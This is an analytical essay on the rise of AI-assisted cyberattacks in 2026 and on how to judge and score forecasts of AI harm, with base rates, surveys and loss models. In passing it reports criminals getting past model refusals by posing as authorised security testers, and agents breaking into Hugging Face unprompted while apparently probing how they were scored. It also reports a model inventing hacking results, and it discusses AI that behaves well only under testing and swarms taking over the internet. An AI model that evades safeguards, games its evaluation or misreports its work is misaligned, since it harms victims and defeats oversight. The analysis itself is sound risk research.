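Bridgewater's analysis found that the number of incidents began to jump around the release of GLM 5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026). A link is plausible because GLM costs about $1.40 per million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), compared with as much as $10 for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its users can run it where neither company can cut them off.

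However, the timing is fairly weak evidence because so much else was changing. Better tools for running agents spread over the same period, and Rapid7 describes a year-long climb in incidents, which doesn't fit a sudden start. GLM also helped defenders. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM 5.2 to fight off OpenAI's agents in July.

### How much of the work AI did

The most detailed evidence comes from ransomware criminals who left records exposed online. The security firm SOCRadar found the records, and The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes the operation. A person wrote instructions for each victim and approved every step, while commercial AI models carried out the intrusion. The records contain 8,257 messages across 133 sessions. When a model refused, the operator described the attack as an authorised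 security test, the same trick that Chinese spies had used on Claude in 2025.

The criminals mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses. They got in through known flaws in remote-access and server software, one of them from 2024. In one case, a single reused password opened a victim's remote-access system, servers, backups and security software. According to their own logs, the criminals had mixed results against the products companies use to detect intruders. SOCRadar estimated that they had targeted 62 organisations. The security company CrowdStrike tracked a larger set of attacks, which targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). Both figures count targets, some of which may not have been breached.

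Orange Cyberdefense, another security firm, counted 7,500 extortion cases over nine months and found none that AI had run automatically. If its researchers could reliably recognise such a case, the true share is very unlikely to be above about one in 2,500. But that is a big assumption, because a stolen file or a ransom note looks much the same whether a person or AI carried out the attack.

The count from Orange Cyberdefense seems to contradict Bridgewater's finding that AI's share has risen sharply because they measured different things. A person approved each step of the operation SOCRadar found, so it would be included in a count of attacks involving AI but not in a count of fully automatic attacks. Attar and Habib themselves write that hackers are not yet broadly using fully autonomous attacks, though they think free models are close to making that possible.

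Shortly before the attack on Britain's benefits department, the NCSC said it was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, and stressed that they were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. The evidence that the attack on the department itself used AI is weaker. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI, then said in the same answer that the government was confirming it. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature "suggested" it. Speed alone is poor evidence of AI, since the Slammer worm reached most of its victims within ten minutes in 2003.

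By autumn 2026, AI was doing much of the work in some attacks, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018. It mostly let criminals exploit familiar weaknesses faster and against more victims. That can still do great harm, because defenders have left so many of them unrepaired.

### The level of harm reached

The Binance theft puts 2026 at level C (one event that costs about a billion dollars or more, or that stops essential services for days). The loss of about $6 billion exceeds that of every event on Johansmeyer's list since NotPetya, though his rules would exclude the theft because it hit a single company. Unlike the damage from a worm, stolen money still exists, and investigators may recover some of it. If AI played only a small part in the theft, the year's largest loss is weak evidence about attacks that use AI.

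The other incidents are harder to classify. Britain's benefits department kept making payments, so it is debatable whether an essential service stopped. The November failures may have been expensive, but they seem to have been separate events, so it would be wrong to count their combined cost as one catastrophe.

No known event in 2026 had reached level B (a single event costing tens of billions of dollars) by early December, and none had come close to level A (thousands of deaths or the breakdown of a nation's essential services).

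### Three open forecasts

| Forecaster | Wording | Made | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attar and Habib | A "one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year" | 13 November 2026 | 13 November 2027 |
| Amodei | In 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | 12 September 2026 | 12 March to 12 September 2027 |
| Leaders interviewed by VandeHei and Allen | Attacks will be "constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive" | 22 November 2026 | 22 May 2028 |

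Only the first gives a probability, and it is far above the historical rate of such events. A clear hit would be an attack that everyone agrees has shaken a national economy, for example by closing a large country's main banks for a week. Attar and Habib don't give a dollar figure or say which country's economy the attack has to hit. If an attack counts as destabilising when it costs at least 0.2% of a country's annual output, the low end of the range that insurance scholars have proposed for a severe event, the threshold is about $60 billion for the United States but only about $4 billion for South Korea, which has suffered a wave of damaging attacks on financial institutions.

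It is also unclear whether a run of smaller attacks would count, or an attack that cost little but made share prices crash. "An attack" most naturally means a single one, so a bad year of many moderate attacks should probably count as a miss.

Attar and Habib also may not believe the chance is really one in three. They write that Bridgewater is "managing money based on" that chance, but a careful investor might plan for a higher risk than they think likely. Bridgewater might also profit if other investors came to share its fears. But an investor who greatly overstates a risk pays for protection it doesn't need, so the figure deserves more weight than a warning from someone with no money at stake.

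Attar and Habib also make a forecast that is easier to test, though they give no number. They expect incidents to keep growing exponentially and see little chance of a slowdown. By mid-2027, anyone could check whether the number of flaws CISA adds to its catalogue each month is still rising, and whether the rise is accelerating. A steady or falling count would be a reason to doubt their larger claim well before November.

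### Amodei's swarm

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes the essay's estimate that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Amodei added that it could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", several times the cost of the worst worm on Johansmeyer's list.

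The statement has a deadline but is still very hard to score. It says that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so it could be true even if no attack happens by September 2027. An actual attack that took over a large share of the world's computers and did $200 billion of damage would clearly confirm it. Without one, the best evidence would be an experiment on a large, isolated copy of many different networks, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could take over the real internet.

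"The entire internet" also needs a definition. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to picture, and that the useful question is what "take over" means in practice. Conficker infected at least five million computers, but nobody would say its author had taken over the internet. Without an agreed threshold, both sides would claim that a botnet of 50 million machines had proved them right.

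Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run because the victims supply the computers. The owner of a commercial model can watch for attackers who rent it and cut them off, and attackers who use a free model still have to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

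A rough calculation shows the limits of Lee's objection. If each agent used 10 million tokens a day, an invented figure, at GLM's price of $1.40 per million, it would cost $14 a day. Assigning an agent to control each of 10 million hijacked machines would cost $140 million a day, more than any criminal gang could sustain. But 1,000 agents would cost only $14,000 a day, and they could look for a new flaw and write an ordinary worm to exploit it. Once released, the worm would spread with the victims paying for the computing power, as Conficker did.

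Lee's argument is therefore strong against a permanent swarm with AI making decisions on every machine, perhaps the most natural reading of Amodei's words. It is much weaker against a worm that AI helped to write, but such a worm would be easier to stop because it couldn't change its methods without new instructions, and defenders could study a copy and block it.

Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. The criticism is fair, because the forecast describes so few steps. Sabin points out that the agents in July had their safety filters turned off for a test, so criminals using the same commercial model would face more obstacles. This difference matters less for attackers who use free models, and Anthropic has seen attackers switch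 to those after its safeguards hindered them.

Other practitioners think that a swarm could do enormous damage without taking over the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage", because they would only need to break into a few widely used software providers. NotPetya, which used no AI, spread from one small software company and cost around $10 billion, so an attack through software providers is the most plausible route to a level B event. Someone could reasonably reject Amodei's forecast and still expect a disaster that costs tens of billions of dollars.

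Amodei was also trying to change what people do, and he committed Anthropic to the first step of a three-part plan to slow AI progress, so his forecast may be self-defeating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds of an AI disaster aren't fixed because they depend on how people respond to the risk. That is true, but he could still give odds with and without his plan.

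### The 18-month outlook

The outlook from VandeHei and Allen's interviews combines two claims, one about cyberattacks on businesses and infrastructure and another that cyber will become "like weather" in 2027, with frequent outages that people have to live with. Faulty patches could make the second claim come true without any increase in attacks, and by VandeHei and Allen's own account, that is mostly what had happened in November.

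Some interviewees went further. Horacio Rozanski, who runs Booz Allen Hamilton, called the present the "fog *before* the war" and expected worse once attackers made full use of agents. His company sells cybersecurity services. Its incident count rose by 27% in October, the smallest increase reported by any firm in the Reuters survey, so its caseload supported his view less strongly than the other reported increases did.

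The forecast could be judged clearly correct only if believers and sceptics had agreed on a measure in advance. One possible measure is at least one attack every three months that stops a bank, airline, hospital group or utility from serving most of its customers for a full day. That would make "constant" and "highly disruptive" countable, but the two sides would still have to agree on what makes an attack more sophisticated than earlier ones.

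The leaders' best-case scenario is easier to check than their main forecast, because "highly disruptive" is vague. Even if things went well, they expected regular, random outages and small scares such as losing bank access or air travel for a day. If 2027 and the first months of 2028 pass with no more day-long failures than in an ordinary year before 2026, their outlook will have been too pessimistic.

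## What the cyber record implies for forecasts of AI harm

By the time Amodei warned of a swarm and Bridgewater gave its one-in-three figure, the public had been hearing similar warnings for 35 years. Some writers think that history should make people sceptical of warnings about AI too. *AI and Cyber*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the parallels "eerily familiar". Two RAND analysts announced in 1993, when hardly anyone was online, that cyberwar was coming. The idea lasted nearly 20 years before Rid pointed out that no such war had happened.

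The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread through the economy over decades. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they use the history of cybersecurity to argue that society can absorb AI-assisted attacks too.

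### The case for lower forecasts

Sceptics distrust warnings about AI partly because officials, executives and sellers of security are again predicting disaster, often while asking for money or new laws. That is a reason to give the warnings little weight, but a worthless warning shouldn't change the estimate of risk in either direction, just as a smoke alarm that goes off at random is no evidence of either fire or safety. The failed forecasts therefore justify returning to the base rate, but not going below it unless people tend to sound the alarm when the danger is lowest, which nobody has shown.

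Adaptive defence is a better reason for optimism, because it reduces the harm itself. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that nobody dealt with them by restricting access to computers. Instead, companies paid outsiders to report bugs, tested software automatically, and improved browsers, operating systems and patching. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but fuzzers became core tools for defenders, who had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

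The two authors also argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so a model can't refuse only the fraudsters' requests. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message.

Sceptics can add that attackers have rarely done as much harm as they could. Ransomware gangs need victims who can pay, states fear retaliation, and an army can destroy a power station more easily with missiles than with a cyberattack. The war in Ukraine and other cases provide strong evidence of this restraint among human attackers.

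### Where the comparison breaks down

Defences took several years to adapt to worms. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that for "a brief period" worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. By Johansmeyer's figures, the five costliest cyber events on record all happened between 2000 and 2004. So even if defences eventually adapt to a new threat, several level B events (each costing tens of billions of dollars) could happen first.

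AI may also give defenders less time to adapt. If the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows about sixfold in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses adopt AI slowly, but they acknowledge that the same delay doesn't apply to attackers, who can cause harm without reorganising a company. The two expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls these "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice, so a tool that lets a well-equipped company secure all its code may do little for them.

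The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that AI could greatly shift the advantage between attackers and defenders, and that the shift may be hard to measure. The report also repeats a common saying that is only half true: defenders must protect everything all the time, while attackers need to succeed only once. An intruder who gets in usually has to complete many more steps without anyone noticing.

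The record on motives comes from human attackers. Fear of retaliation and the wish to be paid can restrain them, but wouldn't restrain an AI system pursuing an aim its makers hadn't intended. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, a motive that appears in none of the older warnings. The case is good evidence that AI can attack without orders, but because the agents did little damage, it is poor evidence that AI would do so on a catastrophic scale.

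In response to such fears, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail low-stakes tests long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Organisations do usually test technology before relying on it. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the testing itself caused the harm. A system that behaved well only during tests would also pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and developers already test for it.

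The closest precedents for an AI that acts without orders are worms that spread further than their creators intended. NotPetya, for example, could destroy Maersk's computers without anyone wanting it to. The cyber record is less reassuring about this kind of harm than about deliberate attacks, because the most expensive events were worms. But an AI agent might change its methods, whereas a worm follows fixed instructions that defenders can study.

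Cyber damage has also been fairly easy to reverse, often by restoring systems from backups, but there is no equivalent for an infected population. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. In the past, few people had both the skill and the wish to kill at random. Aum Shinrikyo had the wish, and AI could give a similar group some of the skill. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can make all of these harder to obtain. They may be right, but testing their argument requires evidence from biology rather than from the cyber record.

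| AI risk | Closest part of the cyber record | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who use AI to break in | Ransomware and insurers' losses | Well, because the attackers still want money |
| States that use AI to hack in wartime | Ukraine since 2022 | Fairly well if they are already firing missiles, less well in a crisis short of war |
| A faulty AI product that many firms rely on | The CrowdStrike outage | Well |
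| AI agents that attack without orders | Worms that escaped their authors' control | Partly, because a worm can't change its plan |
| Pathogens designed with AI's help | Nothing close | Hardly at all |
| Job losses or a slow concentration of power | Nothing close | Not at all, because there is no single event to count |

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay doesn't support a low forecast of harm in war.

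### What survivors can learn from the past

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, covers a much wider range of forecasts. He writes that since the First World War people have expected new weapons, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming to end civilisation, and none has. He describes a recurring pattern in which careful thinkers show that a disaster is possible in principle, others turn it into a vivid story set a decade or two ahead, and the public loses interest after 20 or 30 years. Nobody can prove the careful thinkers wrong, because they only said what might happen. Schwartau's and Panetta's warnings fit this pattern well.

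One objection is that nobody could have written the article if one of those forecasts of extinction had come true. Whether the chance of extinction since 1918 had been 1% a year or one in a million, anyone alive to look back would see a century without extinction. That makes the century weaker evidence than it looks, though how much weaker is debatable.

The objection doesn't apply to smaller disasters. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would leave billions of others to record it, so 35 years without one is evidence that such attacks are rare. We can also learn something about the largest disasters from smaller ones. If AI were going to cause worse and worse accidents until one killed everybody, we should first see some that killed hundreds. That reasoning fails only for a disaster that arrives without smaller ones before it, such as one caused by an AI that behaves well until it has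 enough power to stop pretending.

Landau-Taylor's list has other weaknesses as a base rate. He chose famous fears that hadn't come true, much as the search for "cyber Pearl Harbor" turned up only alarming quotations. Some of the warnings may also have prompted the action that prevented the harm. By his own account, most wealthy countries made industry install pollution controls in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

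Landau-Taylor's best example also shows that enormous harm can occur even when a forecast of catastrophe is wrong. The British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through bombing. It didn't, but by his figures the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, according to Landau-Taylor. Someone who is right to doubt that AI will cause extinction could still badly underestimate the risk that it will kill millions of people.

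Narayanan and Kapoor would reject using the cyber record to forecast AI harm, because they think AI risk has no useful reference class and that probabilities for it are only personal judgements. The range of estimates supports them. The Spectator reports estimates of the chance of doom from under 1% (Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI at Meta) to about 99% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could exterminate humanity). But if there is no reference class, the cyber record can't justify lowering the estimates either. Their claim is also too strong for AI-assisted hacking, where decades of recorded losses from hacking provide a reference class.

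They call catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the doubt. A speculative risk need not be small, and 2% was the right number to plan with until those measurements came in.

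### From 1 in 37 to one in three

Bridgewater's forecast shows how much depends on the reference class. If we provisionally count its "economically destabilizing attack" as a level A event (thousands of deaths or the breakdown of a nation's essential services), Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 37, or odds of 1 to 36. Bridgewater's one in three is odds of 1 to 2, which are 18 times higher. To justify moving from the first estimate to the second, the evidence must be 18 times more likely if such an attack is coming within the year than if it isn't.

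The main evidence for a higher estimate is the surge in attacks in 2026. On a rough count, similar surges occurred in six of the 35 years, or about one in six: 2003 and 2004 (worms), 2017 (WannaCry and NotPetya), 2020 and 2021 (ransomware), and 2022 (wipers in Ukraine). No level A event followed any of them. Even if a surge came before every disaster, it would therefore be at most about six times as likely before a disaster as in other years. That would raise the probability of a disaster from 1 in 37 to at most about 14%.

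2026 was arguably unlike those years, because AI agents did much of the work and some attacked without orders. If nothing similar had ever happened in a quiet year, the factor could be above 18. But novelty alone isn't evidence of a coming catastrophe, because AI was improving quickly and agents would have turned up in break-ins whether or not one was coming.

A forecaster can also easily reach 18 by counting the same evidence several times. They might judge that the rise in incidents, the doubling of zero-days and the faster exploitation of flaws are each 2.6 times as likely before a disaster as otherwise, and multiply the three factors to get about 18 (2.6³). But if cheap AI models caused all three, anyone who knew about one would already partly expect the others, so the true factor is much smaller.

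Some evidence from 2026 points the other way. Rapid7's severe cases held steady, criminals mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and months of attacks produced no level B event. A factor of three to six seems defensible and gives a chance of 8% to 14%. This range may still be too high, because Laplace's rule tends to give high estimates. Starting from 0.5% a year, the same factors give only 1.5% to 3%.

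Changing the reference class moves the answer further than any of this.

| Years taken as comparable | Laplace's estimate | Factor needed to reach one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2025, no level A event | 1 in 37 | 18 |
| 2011–2025, no level A event | 1 in 17 | 8 |
| 1998–2025, two events above $60 billion | 1 in 10 | 4.5 |
| 2026 alone, no such event | 1 in 3 | 1 |

The third row sets the threshold for "destabilizing" at 0.2% of American output, which SoBig and MyDoom both exceed on Johansmeyer's figures. With that threshold, factors of three to six give 25% to 40%, which would make Bridgewater's number reasonable. But that result depends on loss estimates for the two worms that may be badly inflated, and neither worm destabilized an economy.

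If someone thinks AI has made every earlier year irrelevant and so counts only one quiet year, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of catastrophe without any further evidence. It would give the same chance of an asteroid strike after one quiet year, so the number reflects ignorance about the danger more than any sign of it.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent set of estimates. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, before the surge. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030.

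The top level of harm, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no new AI-specific measures. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the chance stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

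| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues improved greatly on the 2014 Pew canvass. They asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, set a deadline and thresholds, and asked for separate estimates with and without a response. Even so, several faults of the cyber forecasts remain.

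Very different outcomes count as the same catastrophe. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would be worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. A loss just over that threshold would also count, though it would be smaller than the loss from Hurricane Katrina. The category "Weapons and cyberattacks" also combines malware with autonomous weapons and bioweapons, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% is about hacking.

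The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, but they left the level below, "severe", ending at $10 billion. The $37 billion that SoBig supposedly cost therefore fits no level.

The conditions make the forecasts harder still to score. In 2026, AI companies set up programmes to find and fix software flaws, so the "no new measures" condition arguably no longer holds. If it doesn't, the 21% forecast will never be scored, because a conditional forecast applies only when its condition is met. It is just as debatable whether those programmes count as "pragmatic" measures, so people in 2030 could disagree about which number to compare with events.

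An average can also be a figure that no expert holds. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They add that these experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, that those who volunteered may be unusually worried, and that the experts rated only risks in their own fields. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

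The 24 numbers don't give an overall forecast either. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all the risks were different descriptions of one disaster, that chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined chance and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

### Models that turn test scores into losses

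A more detailed approach is to work out how AI would change each part of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this with nine models, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

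Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs victims $2 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI increases the number of gangs by 20%, the attempts per gang by 10%, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success by 10%, the expected loss more than doubles to $465 million, because the increases multiply.

Murray and colleagues linked these factors to AI progress using two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked what each factor would be if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine security experts gave estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight models by playing five invented experts.

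In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The two decreases, for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, may be partly an artefact of how Claude made its estimates. Its ranges were often narrower than those in the starting estimates, which cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. On the one scenario that both Claude and human experts estimated, the experts expected much bigger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

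Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts. That caution is sensible, because the models repeat the most common mistake in the cyber forecasts, which is to assume that attackers improve and defenders don't. In the example above, if defenders cut the success rate from 8% to 4%, the loss falls to $232 million, close to its starting value. Murray and colleagues left defence out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They also assumed that attackers could get past any safeguards on the AI. Both choices raise the estimates, though the models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers them.

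These models keep AI's test scores separate from the damage, which most forecasts fail to do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how events could then show that a model is wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and annual losses barely change, its makers know they have to review it.

That check will be difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain why. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved, and once most attackers use AI, there will be few attacks without it to compare with. Sources also disagree widely about damage. Estimates of NotPetya's cost, for example, differ by a factor of 19, which is enough to hide even a tenfold error about a single event.

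Unclear questions can also distort these forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware survey with panels of AI models and found a consistent gap between some of the answers. They traced the gap to an ambiguity about what the estimators should take as given, and a clearer question removed the gap. For example, the chance that a thief steals data is much higher if we assume that the break-in has already succeeded. The AI panels predicted test scores well, but their ranges contained the right answer in only 39% to 80% of cases, so they also tended to be overconfident.

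### Who gains from each forecast

AI companies can gain from alarming forecasts because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and some companies also sell defences. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies and commentators have learned to win attention by exploiting people's taste for apocalypse. But alarm also invites regulation, which gives companies a reason to play down the danger. Amodei's warning came with a plan to slow AI development, which could reduce Anthropic's sales.

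Investors such as Bridgewater also have mixed interests, and critics of the warnings have something at stake too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they want to strengthen the case for the "normal technology" view, so a disaster would damage a position they are known for. Landau-Taylor's theory looks better if the AI forecasts fail. The experts in the Delphi study mostly work on AI risk, a field that attracts more money when the risk looks high. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank didn't influence the results. Banks use AI and fear hackers, so it is hard to say which result this one would have preferred.

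It is not yet clear whether any of these groups is biased, because too few forecasts of AI harm have resolved. Until more do, statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that hospitals and power grids will be at real risk is more persuasive than the same statement from a security firm, as is Anthropic's report that Claude invented some of its hacking results compared with its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

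### How to write a forecast that can be scored

Most of the forecasts that nobody could score lacked something their authors could have added in a sentence or two. A forecast of AI harm should state:

1. **The threshold**, in deaths or dollars, and whether it applies to one event or a total. Laws can supply one. Jackson and colleagues note that California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.
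2. **The data source**, with a substitute in case it stops publishing, as happened in the White Hat tournament.
3. **The dates** on which the period starts and ends.
4. **Accident or attack.** An outage caused by a rushed patch shouldn't count as an attack. If AI has to be involved, the forecast should say who decides that.
5. **The response it assumes**, described so that anyone can check whether it happened, with one probability if it does and another if it doesn't.
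6. **Separate numbers for capability and harm**, so that a high test score can't pass for a disaster.

The Delphi study's 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is worth rewriting. The cyber part could read, "Between 1 January 2028 and 30 September 2030, a single deliberate cyberattack will cause more than $100 billion of direct losses, in 2025 dollars." The loss would be the median of the estimates that insurers and modelling firms publish within a year of the attack. If fewer than three publish an estimate, a panel named in advance would decide. The attack would count whether or not the attacker used AI, because investigators often can't tell, and a separate question could cover AI's role.

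To predict the response, the forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2027, US law will require hospitals and utilities to fix every flaw in CISA's catalogue within 14 days. The probabilities below are invented to show the format.

| Event by 30 September 2030 | If the law passes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that costs over $10 billion | 20% | 25% |
| An attack that costs over $100 billion | 3% | 4% |
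| An accident that costs over $10 billion | 12% | 10% |
| In a published test, an AI takes over a defended copy of a company network without human help | 90% | 90% |

The accident figure is higher with the law because hurried fixes can break things. We can check the forecaster's reasoning by comparing the two thresholds for attacks. Chances of 25% and 4% imply that attacks above $100 billion are about seven times rarer than those above $10 billion, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85. This is between the values of 0.5 and 1.0 obtained by fitting past losses. A forecaster who gave 25% and 24% would be implying that almost every attack above $10 billion also exceeds $100 billion.

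Suppose no such law passes and the worst attack by the deadline costs $40 billion. That loss would fall into the gap in the Delphi study's scale. With the thresholds used here, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.56 for the lower threshold and 0.002 for the higher one. If an AI has also passed the network test, the capability forecast scores 0.01, but nobody can use that success to excuse the poor score on harm.
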